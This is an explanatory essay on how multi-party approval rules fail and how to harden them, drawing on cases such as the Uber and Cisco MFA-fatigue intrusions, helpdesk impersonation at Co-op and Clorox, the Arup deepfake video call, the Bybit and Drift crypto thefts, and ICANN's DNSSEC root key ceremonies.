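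Uber suffered an intrusion of this kind in September 2022. According to Uber's *Security update* (2022), the attacker had probably bought an outside contractor's password on the dark web. Each time the attacker tried to log in, the contractor received an approval request, and eventually the contractor accepted one. The attacker then got into several other employees' accounts, which gave access to more of the company's tools. Dark Reading reported that the attacker had also messaged the contractor on WhatsApp, posing as tech support, and asked them to accept the request. Uber's statement did not mention this. The difference affects the remedy, since accepting a request to stop the notifications is a different mistake from accepting one in the belief that tech support needs it.

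An attacker used both methods against Cisco, the networking company, in 2022. The attacker took over an employee's personal Google account, which held work passwords saved in the employee's browser (Cisco Talos, the company's threat research group, 2022). The attacker then triggered login prompts, and callers who claimed to represent trusted support organizations phoned the employee over several days. After the employee accepted a prompt, the attacker registered new devices on the work account and no longer needed the employee's help. Cisco found no evidence that the attacker had reached its most critical systems, such as those for product development. In July 2025, another caller deceived a Cisco representative and exported basic profile information from a customer database (Cisco, 2025).

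Security staff call the repeated prompts "MFA fatigue", after multi-factor authentication, which means logins that need more than a password. The attacker causes this fatigue on purpose, unlike the fatigue of an ordinary workload, but exhaustion may matter less than the name suggests. Cisco Talos' *How are attackers trying to bypass MFA* describes 15,000 push attacks recorded from June 2023 to May 2024 by Duo, Cisco's login-approval business. Users accepted 5% of them. Most who accepted had received one to five requests, and very few had received 20 or more. In the United States, attempts peaked between 8 and 9 a.m. Eastern time, when many people were logging in anyway. Many victims therefore probably mistook the prompt for one from their own login.

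A quorum protects fairly well against false login prompts. If an attacker had the passwords of five approvers, and each had an independent 5% chance of accepting a false prompt, the attacker would get into at least one account 23% of the time but three or more only 0.12% of the time. The real acceptance rate for approvers could be higher or lower, since Duo's data cover all kinds of users. The larger problem is that the five approvers usually share a help desk.

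### Callers who pose as employees

In helpdesk pretexting, a caller poses as an employee who can't log in and asks for a reset. Genuine callers have lost the password or phone they would normally use to prove who they are, so helpdesk staff rely on weaker evidence, such as an employee number or a manager's name, which an impostor can look up or buy.

*Help desks targeted in social engineering campaign targeting HR applications* (Diallo, 2025) describes callers who obtained a password reset and then registered their own phones or apps to approve future logins. This let them approve their own login attempts. They then changed the bank details in the employee's payroll record.

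The clearest confirmed case is the April 2025 attack on Co-op, a British retailer. Rob Elsey, its chief digital information officer, told Parliament's Business and Trade Sub-Committee that the attackers got an employee's account reset by impersonating the employee and answering several security questions correctly. They started misusing the account about an hour later. Co-op's systems raised an alarm within minutes, but the attackers still copied members' names and contact details, and restoring service took about two weeks (*Oral evidence*, 2025).

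Attackers had got into the systems of Marks and Spencer (M&S), another British retailer, eight days earlier. Its chairman, Archie Norman, told the Business and Trade Sub-Committee that they had used "sophisticated impersonation" and that their entry partly involved another company. M&S took two days to notice and expected to lose about £300 million in profit before insurance. Press reports pointed to an outside help desk, but Norman did not tell the committee whom the attackers had deceived.

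Even less is certain about the September 2023 attack on MGM Resorts, the casino company. In a filing the next month, MGM Resorts (2023) estimated that the attack had cost it about $100 million in earnings, but did not explain how the intruders got in. The popular story that they got in through a ten-minute call to the help desk comes from a social media post by a group that collects malware, which attributed the claim to the attackers. The story is plausible, since Caesars, a rival casino company attacked at about the same time, told regulators that its attackers had deceived an outside IT support firm. But MGM has not confirmed the story, and Hotel Dive, a trade publication, called the incident an "alleged" social engineering attack.

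In July 2025 the bleach maker Clorox sued Cognizant, which ran its help desk, over a 2023 cyberattack. Clorox alleges that Cognizant's staff gave passwords to a hacker who called and asked for them. Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025) describes partial transcripts in the complaint, in which staff allegedly comply without asking for an employee number or a manager's name. Clorox also says it had given Cognizant "straight-forward procedures" for checking callers, according to CRN's *Clorox Sues Cognizant For Allegedly Providing Network Credentials Without Authentication*. Cognizant replied that Clorox had hired it for a narrow set of help desk services and that it had performed them reasonably.

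In March 2026 a California judge dismissed a claim of intentional misrepresentation but let most of Clorox's suit against Cognizant continue (Atkins, 2026, *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing*). Hunton's *Can You Bypass a Liability Cap?* adds that the court declined to strike the claim for about $380 million in damages. At this stage a court asks whether the allegations would support a claim if they were true, and Clorox has not yet proved them at trial.

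Clorox says its help desk failed because staff skipped the security questions, a problem that stricter supervision could fix. At Co-op, the attackers answered the questions, so preventing that kind of attack requires a different kind of proof of identity.

### Attacks in 2026

By 2026, callers were often posing as the help desk. Microsoft has tracked a campaign since May in which attackers call or text employees on their personal phones, claim that a login setting needs an urgent update, and send a link to a fake Microsoft page. Once inside an account, they register their own phone or app so they can approve later logins. Help Net Security's *Attackers call employees’ personal phones to break into Microsoft 365 accounts* (2026) adds that the attackers sometimes use the stolen account to send the same request to coworkers. This seriously weakens a quorum because approvers who would hang up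 on a stranger may trust a message from a fellow approver's real account.

Some callers target the people most likely to hold approval rights. Help Net Security's *IT help-desk vishing tricks executives into handing over Microsoft 365 access* (2026) reports a finding by the security company Arctic Wolf that one group most often called directors, vice presidents and other executives. Others call almost anyone. Help Net Security's *Fake IT help desk callers got by on little more than names* (2026) reports that in attacks Cisco's researchers investigated in the third quarter of 2026, the callers seemed to know little beyond names and email addresses.

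People at security companies fall for these calls too. On August 22, 2026, callers phoned several employees of the security company ReliaQuest, posing as a named member of its security team. One employee typed a password into a fake page and approved the prompt. ReliaQuest (2026) said that the attackers could see its login dashboard but could not open any application, because the company accepted connections only from its own devices. The extortion group ShinyHunters claimed a bigger success. Going by the description in Help Net Security's *ShinyHunters taunts ReliaQuest after its own employee falls for social engineering attack* (2026), the screenshots the group published appear to show access to a login account, which is consistent with ReliaQuest's version.

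### The Arup video call

In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message that seemed to come from the company's chief financial officer in Britain. It asked for a secret transaction, and the employee suspected a scam. The employee stopped doubting the request after joining a video call with people who looked and sounded like the chief financial officer and several colleagues, and made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million, or about $25 million.

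Hong Kong police said that everyone else on the call was fake and that the criminals had created them from public video and audio. The fake colleagues mostly gave instructions and hardly interacted with the employee. The fraud was discovered when the employee checked with head office.

Adding more faces to the call gave the employee almost no new information, although seeing several familiar people agree would normally be good evidence. The criminals controlled who appeared, and a criminal who can fake one face can usually fake three. Suppose the employee thought there was a 10% chance that any one face was fake. The chance that all three were fake would be one in 1,000 if each were faked independently, but here it stays close to 10%.

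An approval rule has the same weakness if approvers confirm a request on a call that the requester arranged. Each approver could see the others appear to agree when all of the others are being impersonated. It is unclear from public accounts whether Arup required a second employee to approve the transfers. If it did, the criminals could have invited that person to the same call.

### Better prompts and hardware keys

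With number matching, the login screen shows a number that the employee has to type into the phone instead of tapping "approve". If an attacker starts the login, the number appears on the attacker's screen, so an employee who just wants the prompts to stop can't accept by accident.

Number matching should prevent most careless approvals, though Cisco's researchers recommend it without measuring how much it helps. It works less well against a caller, who can tell the employee the number, or a fake page that displays it. It would probably have stopped the Uber attack as Uber's statement describes it, but might not have if the attacker was also posing as tech support.

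A hardware security key is stronger because it doesn't depend on the employee noticing the fake page. When the key signs a login, the signature covers the address of the website that asked for it, so a signature made for a fake site won't work on the real one.

The evidence for these keys is better than for most defenses. In 2022 attackers sent text messages to employees of Cloudflare, an internet services company, and three employees typed their passwords into a fake page. Cloudflare said the attackers still couldn't log in because it required hardware keys. A very similar attack at about the same time breached Twilio, a communications company. Google said in 2018 that it knew of no successful phishing of its more than 85,000 employees' work accounts since it began requiring keys in early 2017. In 2019 it reported that keys had blocked all targeted attacks on its users' accounts, compared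 with 90% for phone prompts. Google and Cloudflare were reporting on their own security, and Google also sells keys, but the results fit the way the keys work.

Hardware keys do not protect an account if its owner can still log in with a phone prompt, or if the help desk will register a new device for a convincing caller. A company that offers approvers hardware keys also has to turn off the weaker methods for them.

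### Calling back on a known number

An employee who gets a call from the help desk can hang up and call back on the number in the company directory. The help desk can do the same when a caller asks for a reset. Calling back avoids a line the attacker chose, and would probably have exposed the Arup fraud before the first transfer.

The help desk has to check requests using a phone number that an attacker couldn't have changed. Cisco's researchers have seen attackers take over a contractor's account and change the phone number on it. The help desk should therefore use a number that was on file well before the request, and send a warning to the old number whenever somebody changes it.

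Calling back does not work if the employee really has lost the phone. The help desk can then call the employee's manager, who may be able to confirm the request in person. A manager who confirms it by video call could be fooled by a deepfake, as the employee at Arup was. There seem to be no good published figures on how many fraudulent resets a call-back prevents. Busy staff will also be tempted to skip it when the caller sounds upset or senior.

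### How account recovery limits a quorum

If a rule requires M approvals, but any R members of the support staff can together reset every approver's account, the effective quorum is at most the smaller of M and R. A help desk worker who can reset every account could defeat the rule without being dishonest, by mistakenly resetting M approvers' accounts for an impostor.

The table shows the effect on a 3-of-5 rule, assuming for illustration that an attacker has a 5% chance of capturing each approver directly and a 20% chance of fooling any one help desk worker. Where a reset needs two workers, they are assumed to decide independently, so the attacker has a 4% chance of fooling both.

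| Who can reset an approver | Chance of capture if the attacker must fool the desk separately for each approver | Chance of capture if one successful story works for all five |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody, by phone | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| One worker | 9.3% | 20.1% |
| Two workers | 0.6% | 4.1% |

A single approver whose account nobody can reset by phone has a 5% chance of being captured. The five approvers are easier to capture than that if one worker alone can reset their accounts. Requiring two workers helps a great deal, but only if the second one checks the caller's identity again. If the second worker trusts the first one's notes, the chance of fooling both is close to 20%.

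Diallo recommends that front-line help desk staff no longer be able to reset passwords or login devices. After checking a caller's identity, the staff could instead issue a temporary code that expires and doesn't work for administrators or other valuable targets. Diallo also recommends that two people authorize temporary access to powerful roles. A company could apply the same rule to resets for the few people who approve dangerous acts, while the ordinary help desk continues to handle everyone else's.

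It also helps to delay approvals after an approver's login is reset. The company can let the approver read email at once but not approve anything for three days, and tell the other approvers about the reset. Co-op's attackers began misusing the account after an hour, and M&S found its intruders after two days, so a three-day wait would have been longer than both. But a patient attacker could wait longer, so the delay is useful mainly if the notice reaches the real approver, who can then object.

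These measures delay help for an approver who really is locked out, perhaps during an emergency. Giving each approver a spare hardware key in advance, to keep in a safe, avoids many resets. The company must also protect the accounts of the staff who perform resets. If one administrator can reset the accounts of both staff members needed for a reset, an attacker who persuades that administrator can take over both accounts and use them to reset the approvers' accounts.

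## Approvers who are shown a false request

An attacker who can change what approvers see doesn't need to take over their accounts. Even if every approver is honest and pays close attention, they can still approve something different from what is on the screen. The best evidence comes from cryptocurrency thefts, because a blockchain keeps a public record of what people signed, which investigators can compare with what the signers thought they were signing.

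### The Bybit theft

On February 21, 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. The FBI, in *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025), attributed the theft to North Korea.

The money was in a cold wallet, whose keys stay offline, and each transaction needed three signatures. The signers viewed and approved requests on a web page run by Safe, which supplies wallet software. Each signer's key was on a hardware wallet, a small device that signs transactions.

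The attack began at Safe, the supplier. According to Safe's account in The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025), the thieves broke into a Safe developer's laptop on February 4, probably by tricking the developer into downloading a doctored software project. The developer was one of very few employees with high-level access. The thieves hijacked the developer's open sessions on Amazon's cloud service, which let them skip the second login step, and timed their activity to match the developer's schedule.

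By February 19 the thieves had altered the signing page. According to The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025), Sygnia, a forensic firm that Bybit hired, found that the added code activated only for transactions from Bybit's wallet or one other address, which probably belonged to the thieves. The page worked normally for everyone else, so other customers had nothing to report.

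On February 21, Bybit's signers set out to make a routine transfer of ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, from the cold wallet to one for daily use. In *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025) reconstructed what the altered code did when a signer approved the transfer. The code saved a copy of the real request, then replaced it with a false one, which it sent to the hardware wallet. Once the signer had signed, the code restored the real request on the page and attached the signature for the false one. The next signer would therefore have seen an ordinary transfer that a colleague had already approved.

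| Field | A routine transfer | What the signers signed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Destination | Bybit's own wallet | A program the thieves had written |
| Amount of ether | The sum to move | Zero |
| Data | Empty | An instruction labeled "transfer", for zero tokens |
| Operation | 0, an ordinary call | 1, a delegate call |

The theft was possible because the transaction's operation field specified a delegate call. An ordinary call sends money or an instruction to an outside program. A delegate call runs the outside program as if it were part of the wallet, so it can change what the wallet has stored. Bybit's wallet was a small program on the blockchain that held the money but took its rules, including the need for three signatures, from a second program whose address it stored. The thieves' program replaced that address with the address of another program they controlled. The wallet then followed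 the thieves' rules, and they emptied it without any more signatures. Two minutes after the false transaction went through, they restored the original page.

Sygnia found no break-in at Bybit itself. Bybit stood to benefit from that finding, but Safe confirmed that the attack came through the machine of one of Safe's own developers.

People disagree more about how careful the signers were. In Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, Andrew Fierman of Chainalysis, which traced the stolen money, said the signers had approved the transaction without verifying the full details on the hardware device. Rivas and colleagues also think the signers trusted the page, but show how hard the check would have been. Even a device that could display the separate fields would have shown long strings of characters much like those of a normal request. Bybit had also made a genuine delegate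 call on January 14, so the "1" marking this one would not necessarily have worried anyone. An expert who studied the device might have stopped the theft, but studying the page would not have helped because it showed a false request.

### Why more signers would not have helped

Sygnia found the altered code on every machine that had started or signed the transaction. Requiring more than three signers would not have helped if they all relied on the same page, because each would have seen the same false transfer. The altered page was a common-cause failure, like a breach of a login provider that all the approvers share.

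Extra signers help if each has some chance of spotting the problem on the device. With a 20% chance each, three signers would all miss it 51% of the time and five would all miss it 33% of the time. But under a quorum rule, a signer who has doubts and declines may not stop the request, because another signer can approve it instead, so a signer with doubts must be able to halt the request for everyone.

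In October 2024, thieves took about $50 million from the cryptocurrency lending project Radiant Capital, according to its *Post-mortem*. Malware on developers' computers displayed harmless transactions while the developers signed others. Radiant told the news site The Record that simulations and standard checks had shown no obvious discrepancies. The project required approval from any 3 of 11 signers, which gave the thieves more people to target, as the security company Halborn points out.

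In July, the Indian exchange WazirX lost about $230 million when, according to Halborn, three of its signers and one at Liminal, its custody provider, approved a change to the program controlling its wallet. The news site PYMNTS reports that WazirX said Liminal's page had not matched what the signers signed. Liminal blames WazirX's machines and says its own server rejected a mismatched request after the attackers had obtained the signature.

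### The Drift theft

On April 1, 2026, thieves took about $285 million from Drift, an exchange on the Solana blockchain. A Security Council of five people controlled its settings. Any two of them could change the administrator, and the change took effect immediately.

The Bybit thieves got the signatures during one routine transfer, while the Drift thieves collected approvals in advance. *Drift Protocol Exploit* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, explains that a signed Solana transaction normally expires after about 90 seconds. But Solana has a feature called a durable nonce, for people who need to sign now and submit later, which keeps a signed transaction valid until somebody changes a value in a separate account. A signer who has second thoughts can't withdraw the signature without the help of whoever controls that account.

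BlockSec, a blockchain security company, published *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026) two days after the theft. It combines Drift's timeline with public transaction data. The table separates what Drift said from what others concluded.

| Date | Event | Who says so |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From fall 2025 | People posing as a trading firm meet Drift staff and deposit over $1 million | Crowell & Moring, partly citing Drift |
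| From March 11 | The thieves create a token and trade it with themselves to give it a price near $1 | BlockSec |
| March 23 | Four durable nonce accounts appear, two of them linked to council members | Drift |
| March 27 | A change of council member cancels approvals from the old council | BlockSec |
| March 30 | A new durable nonce account appears, linked to a member of the new council | BlockSec, which infers that the thieves again had two approvals |
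| April 1 | Two transactions signed in advance give the thieves administrative control | BlockSec; Drift confirms the takeover |

The thieves then made their token acceptable as collateral, set its price themselves, loosened the withdrawal limits and borrowed real assets against the token. BlockSec counted 31 withdrawals in about 12 minutes.

Bloomberg Law's *A $280 Million Crypto Hack Exposes a Human Weak Link in DeFi* (2026) reports that Drift confirmed on the day of the theft that the attackers had used durable nonces to take over the council's powers. Drift later blamed a North Korean group. Briefly's *Drift Loses $285 Million in Durable Nonce Social Engineering Attack* quotes the phrase "unauthorized or misrepresented transaction approvals", which leaves open whether the two council members saw a false description or somebody used their devices without their knowledge. BlockSec thinks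 they received phishing or misleading requests, and Crowell & Moring write that they signed unwittingly, but neither describes what was on their screens. Drift is therefore weaker evidence than Bybit about false displays, though it is better evidence about the danger of approvals that stay valid.

### A second display on separate equipment

After the Bybit theft, Barda, Ziakin and Vanunu called for validating every transaction through several independent channels (*The Bybit Incident*, 2025). *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack*, by the security company Trail of Bits, gives a concrete version. A signer runs a checking program on a separate, secure workstation and compares its result with the hardware wallet's screen. Trail of Bits acknowledges that it guessed at some details of Bybit's setup, but this check doesn't depend on them.

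A second machine provides an independent display only if it reads the request that the hardware wallet is about to sign and interprets it with software from a different supplier. A second laptop that loaded the same web page would have shown Bybit's signers the same false transfer.

Suppose a signer sees each request on two displays from different suppliers, and each supplier has an independent 0.5% chance of being under an attacker's control. If the signer always compares the displays, the chance that both are false is one in 40,000. If the signer skips the comparison one time in ten, the chance that a false request gets through rises to about one in 1,900. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from the skipped comparisons, which is a good reason to have a machine block the signature until somebody has compared the displays.

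A company could also have its signers view requests on pages from different suppliers. Under a 3-of-5 rule, if no more than two signers rely on the same supplier's page, an attacker who alters one page can't deceive a quorum. This costs more, and the signers will need help with several unfamiliar programs.

### Tying an approval to its content

A cryptographic hash is a short string of characters that software calculates from a request. Changing anything in the request, even one digit of an amount, gives a different hash. A signature covers the hash, so nobody can move the signature to another request.

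This protection worked at Bybit, but the signers had signed the hash of the false request. A hash helps an approver only if someone separately computes the hash of the intended request. Trail of Bits advises comparing every character of the two hashes. People tend to check only the first few and last few, which isn't safe. If a signer checks only eight characters of an Ethereum hash, an attacker needs about 4.3 billion attempts on average to find a false request that matches them, which a fast computer can make quickly. A program can compare the full hashes without skipping characters.

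Rivas and colleagues found that Safe had apparently accepted signatures that did not match the requests on its page, and that it added a check for this after the Bybit theft. The check would expose the trick used on Bybit, but only after the signer has signed. Anyone with enough signatures can send them directly to the blockchain, as the thieves did. To stop such a theft, a check therefore has to happen before the device signs, or in the wallet itself before it carries out the request.

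An approval should also apply only under the conditions in which it was given. Drift tied approvals to a particular council, so the ones the thieves had collected became invalid when the council's membership changed on March 27. The thieves got new approvals within a few days. BlockSec suggests the change may even have helped them, since council members expect unusual administrative requests during a handover.

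### Expiry

An attacker has more difficulty collecting approvals one at a time if they expire. Suppose that, during a ten-day campaign, each of two approvers falls for one false request at a random moment. If approvals never expire, the attacker ends up with both. If each lasts an hour, there is only a 0.8% chance that both are valid at once.

Making approvals expire gives less protection against an attacker who can choose the timing. It would not have helped Bybit, where the signers were all working on the same transfer. On Drift, the ordinary 90-second limit would have forced the thieves to submit the first approval almost immediately. Somebody might then have noticed a half-approved request to hand over the exchange on the public blockchain while the thieves sought the second council member's approval.

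Short time limits on approvals are inconvenient for signers who are in different time zones or keep a key in a vault. A company can allow them a day or two, but a signer should always be able to cancel an approval without anyone else's help.

### Time locks

A time lock delays an approved change, so approvers can discover a mistake before it takes effect. Crowell & Moring recommend a delay of 24, 48 or 72 hours for major financial or administrative changes. On Drift, even the shortest delay would have left the change of administrator publicly visible for a day before the thieves could use it.

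The Bybit theft shows why an alarm needs to be paired with a delay. Barda and colleagues, who work for the security company Check Point, say that its monitoring system identified the transaction as a critical attack in real time, though this is a company's claim about its own product. Even if the alarm was immediate, the transaction was already on the blockchain, and the wallet had no delay during which anyone could cancel it.

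A time lock also depends on somebody checking the pending request on a display the attacker hasn't altered. A 24-hour delay that starts on Friday evening ends before most offices reopen, whereas a 72-hour delay lasts until Monday evening. Canceling should take fewer people than approving, perhaps only one. If one person can cancel, one mistaken or malicious person can block a change, which is acceptable for rare changes of control but would be intolerable for daily payments.

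Emergencies are the main argument against long delays. If thieves are exploiting a flaw in an exchange's software, its administrators may have only minutes to respond. One solution is to let them stop withdrawals immediately but make them wait before they can move money, change the administrator or loosen a limit. An attacker who gains their powers could then cause an outage, but would still have to wait to steal anything. The delay must also apply to any request to shorten or remove it.

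### Refusing dangerous requests automatically

Software can block some requests regardless of what the approvers decide. Bybit's cold wallet mostly sent ether to the exchange's own hot wallet, so it rarely needed a delegate call. Trail of Bits recommends disabling delegate calls altogether. Rivas and colleagues suggest a simpler wallet program that can only make transfers. Either measure would have stopped the theft even if every signer was deceived. Similarly, a short list of permitted operations could have blocked the delegation that thieves used at Binance.

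This rule would also have blocked Bybit's genuine delegate call in January, so the company would have needed another way to make that transfer. But a fixed rule has an advantage over software that looks for suspicious behavior. Bybit already had an AI system that screened withdrawals. Oded Vanunu, who worked on Check Point's analysis, told Communications of the ACM that such systems struggle when attackers deceive people before a transaction reaches the blockchain, because the result can look normal.

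Drift would sometimes need to change its administrator, so it could not ban such changes. It could have made them harder than other decisions by requiring a time lock and more approvals. Crowell & Moring suggest requiring a majority, such as three of five. The thieves may have had to deceive Drift's members one by one, in which case a third approval could have made the theft much harder. It would have helped little at Bybit, where every approver was shown the same false page.

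### Approvers who cannot read code

This may seem too much to ask of approvers, since few directors or finance staff can read a raw transaction, and hiring only people who can would leave very few candidates. According to The Hacker News, Safe said after the theft that the difficulty of verifying a transaction's outcome was an industry-wide problem and not only a matter of educating users. Safe had an interest in spreading the blame, but Rivas and colleagues' description of what a hardware wallet displays supports its claim.

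A signer who can't tell a transfer from a change of control would not count as one of the two required people under the US Air Force's stricter rule for nuclear work. An organization that can't find enough experts has to make the requests simple enough for its current signers to understand.

The usual proposal is for the signing device to show the request in plain language. A finance director can check a message such as "Send 1,000 ether to Bybit's hot wallet." Ethereum has a standard for readable messages, EIP-712, but Rivas and colleagues found it insufficient for requests like Bybit's. It can label the outer fields, such as destination and amount, without explaining an instruction inside the data field.

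A poor translation could be worse than none. The false instruction at Bybit had the same name and format as an ordinary token transfer, so a device that translated only the name might have displayed "transfer zero tokens", which sounds harmless. The translation needs to describe what would change, which for Bybit meant something like "This replaces the program that controls the wallet." A device can work this out by simulating the transaction, provided it simulates the exact data it is about to sign rather than a copy from a computer that may have malware. If it can't work out the effect, it should refuse to sign.

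This approach works well for payments, since most are alike and one sentence can describe them. It works less well for a software change of several thousand lines, or for a request to use an AI model's weights when the approver sees only a stated reason. A short summary of such a request leaves out most of what could go wrong, and the approver has to trust whoever wrote it. The organization can have an expert examine the full request on separate equipment and give that expert a veto. This makes the expert an obvious target for bribery and deception, so the rule should still require the other approvals.

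## Incidents in root key ceremonies and certificate authorities

The Domain Name System (DNS) is the directory that turns a website's name into a numerical address. Unlike Bybit's signers, the people who sign for it have an independent copy of the request to compare with their screens. Four times a year, someone reads the request aloud from that copy while the others check it. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet names, films these ceremonies and publishes the recordings, so outsiders can see what happened to a multi-party rule when a lock jammed and, another time, when the approvers could not travel.

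### What the root key protects

DNS originally gave computers no way to detect a forged answer, so an attacker could send people to a malicious site even if they had typed the right address. An extension called DNSSEC prevents this with a chain of signatures. As ICANN's *Inside the Room* (2026) explains, the root key signs a second key, which signs the entries at the top level of DNS. A computer that already knows the root key can check everything below it.

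ICANN holds the root key, and the US company Verisign holds the second key, which it replaces every three months. According to CircleID's *Verisign’s Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies*, Verisign signs with the second key whenever an entry changes, but ICANN uses the root key only when the keys themselves change. This allows ICANN to keep the root key offline and protect it with a procedure too slow for daily work.

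### How a ceremony runs

ICANN has two sites for the ceremony, one in El Segundo, California, and a replica in Culpeper, Virginia. Both store the root key in hardware security modules. IANA is the part of ICANN that manages the root, and its *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) divides access among several people.

| Role | What the person holds or does |
| --- | --- |
| First safe controller | Knows the combination to the safe that contains the modules |
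| Second safe controller | Knows the combination to the safe that contains the deposit boxes |
| Ceremony administrator | Holds a guard key needed for every deposit box |
| Seven outside volunteers | Each hold the other key to one box, which contains a smart card |
| Internal witness | Goes into the ceremony room and safe room with the administrator |

Activating a module takes three of the seven smart cards. Under this procedure, using the root key requires at least seven people: the two safe controllers, the administrator, the witness and three volunteers. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets a single PIN for all the cards and publishes it, so the protection comes from having the card rather than knowing a secret. The volunteers must come from separate organizations and can't be affiliated with ICANN or Verisign. A quorum of them must stay in the room while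 the module is active.

Verisign prepares the request a month or two in advance. At the ceremony, staff start a laptop from a disc that nobody can alter, connect it to the module and load the request. The laptop displays the request's cryptographic hash as a list of words. A Verisign representative proves their identity and then reads out the words from Verisign's own copy, while the volunteers and other participants compare them with the screen. If the lists match, the administrator tells the program to sign.

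This check would expose a request altered between Verisign and the laptop, but not one altered inside Verisign before the company calculated the hash, because both lists would then match. The signing program also checks that the request follows from the previous quarter's.

Auditors and other outside witnesses watch the ceremony, and anyone can follow the live broadcast. Afterward, IANA publishes the script with the participants' notes, footage from several cameras, and the logs from the laptop and the hardware security module.

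### Ceremony 40 and the failed lock

Ceremony 40 was scheduled for February 12, 2020, in El Segundo. The manufacturer was discontinuing the locks on the two safes, so staff arranged to open each lock one last time and replace it. They replaced the first lock successfully, but the other failed and its safe would not open. IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) reports that staff found the fault during maintenance on February 11.

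*Drilling for the KSK* (APNIC, 2020), written by one of the volunteers, describes what followed. Volunteers travel from around the world and usually stay only for the planned date and a backup date the next day. This time three of them could stay longer, which was exactly the number needed. A certified locksmith then drilled through the safe to release the lock, the method the manufacturer recommends. The job should have taken a few hours but took two days.

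In *Update on Root KSK Ceremony 40*, Kim Davies, who ran IANA, kept the public informed as the work overran. He had announced that the ceremony would start at 18:00 UTC on Saturday, February 15, but two hours before then he wrote that repairs were continuing. The ceremony took place that evening without a few optional steps, and a volunteer who later described the events just caught a postponed flight to Australia.

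The delay did no harm because the signatures were not needed until April 1. IANA's 2022 procedure requires each ceremony to be held at least 33 days before the quarter it covers. By that standard, ceremony 40 had 13 days to spare. If one of the three volunteers had needed to leave, ICANN could have called everyone back later or moved the ceremony to Virginia. IANA's *KSK Emergency Rollover Plan* treats a lost or stolen root key as a high-level incident and a late ceremony or missing volunteers as a medium-level one, which is reasonable only while there is still time to try again.

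The volunteers are harder to rely on because they are independent. No contract obliges them to attend, and ICANN can't order them to change their travel plans. Four attended ceremony 57 in April 2025, according to LACNIC (2025), so there would still have been a quorum if one had been absent, but not two.

### Ceremony 41 without the card holders

Ten weeks after the drilling, the pandemic kept nearly all the volunteers at home. The next ceremony was due in Virginia on April 23, 2020. If nobody signed anything before July, computers that check DNSSEC signatures would start rejecting genuine answers, and much of the internet would stop working for their users. ICANN's board considered four options, which its *Minutes* (2020) rank from best to worst.

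| Option | Plan | When to move to the next option |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Hold the ceremony in Virginia as usual | If staff lost confidence that it could go ahead on the planned date |
| B | Choose another date and use only the three volunteers based in the United States | If this could not happen by May 8 |
| C | Hold it in California with the fewest possible people, all from the Los Angeles area | If this could not happen by June 19 |
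| D | Stop signing the root and ask network operators worldwide to turn off DNSSEC checks | None |

Option B still required three volunteers but left only three to draw on instead of seven, so one sick volunteer would have stopped the ceremony. Option D depended on operators turning off DNSSEC checks. ICANN could not make every operator do this in time, and expected widespread outages and possibly fatal damage to trust in DNSSEC.

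Writing the options down in advance mattered because each had a deadline and a named decision-maker. The head of IANA could move from A to B, ICANN's president from B to C, and only the board from C to D. Without those limits, staff under pressure might have chosen the easiest option too early or waited too long for the best one. Option C's deadline of June 19 still sacrificed some safety because it was only 12 days before the signatures were needed.

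ICANN chose option C. Four volunteers sent their deposit box keys to California, where ICANN staff acted as their surrogates. ICANN said the keys had traveled separately and gone to different staff members for safekeeping. On April 23, only seven people were in the facility. The volunteers watched online and could ask questions or object.

IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 41* (2020) records that staff signed for three calendar quarters at once instead of one, so they did not need another ceremony that year. They made some signatures nearly a year before they would expire, although IANA's policy normally allows no more than 180 days.

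The Drift thieves exploited approvals that people had given long before they were used. ICANN's approvals were also given early, but they were much safer. Each signature endorsed particular Verisign keys and was valid for only 21 days, on dates fixed in advance. A thief who stole the signatures would also have needed Verisign's matching private key. ICANN kept the signatures for later quarters in secure storage and released them to Verisign on the usual schedule, so it could have destroyed unused ones if something went wrong.

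### Did lending the keys destroy confidence?

Davies had described the plan to DNS engineers on a public mailing list in March. Under it, staff could get three volunteers' cards without the volunteers present, either by having them send their keys or by drilling the boxes. Myasoedov (2020) replied that using the cards in the holders' absence would "shatter confidence" in the whole arrangement and that ICANN should avoid it.

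The ceremony includes outside volunteers because they don't work for ICANN. If staff use the volunteers' keys, the module still requires three cards, but one employer controls everyone who handles them. The number of outsiders a manager would have to persuade in order to misuse the root key then falls from three to zero.

ICANN's board accepted that option C might weaken trust. It responded that an outside auditor would supervise, the ceremony would meet the usual audit standards, and staff would publish all the usual recordings and documents. It also promised a better live broadcast, so that people who were absent could interrupt with concerns. Staff had consulted the volunteers, and the board hoped the volunteers would agree that this was the right compromise.

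Many protections remained. The key stayed inside the module, which still needed three cards, and staff still followed a public script on camera. But a volunteer in the room can refuse to hand over a card or stop cooperating when something looks wrong. A volunteer on a video link sees only what the cameras show and can only object, leaving the people in the room to decide whether to stop.

In an emergency, though, the volunteers could never fully block ICANN. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025), if the volunteers can't come and there is no time to reschedule, staff may drill the deposit boxes while filming themselves. The volunteers' keys therefore work partly like seals, making it hard for ICANN to open a box secretly.

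Lending the keys gave up some of that protection, since a box opened with a key is left with no drill hole. The cards inside were still in tamper-evident packaging, which could reveal an earlier opening if somebody checked it. Between the keys' arrival and the ceremony, staff held them unobserved, and the volunteers had to trust that the different staff members would not collude.

Myasoedov was right about what the change took away, but ICANN had a good case for making it. A staff-only ceremony under cameras was less dangerous than turning off the checks worldwide. Unlike a bank checker who quietly shares a password, the volunteers knew what their keys would be used for when they handed them over, and everyone could watch them being used.

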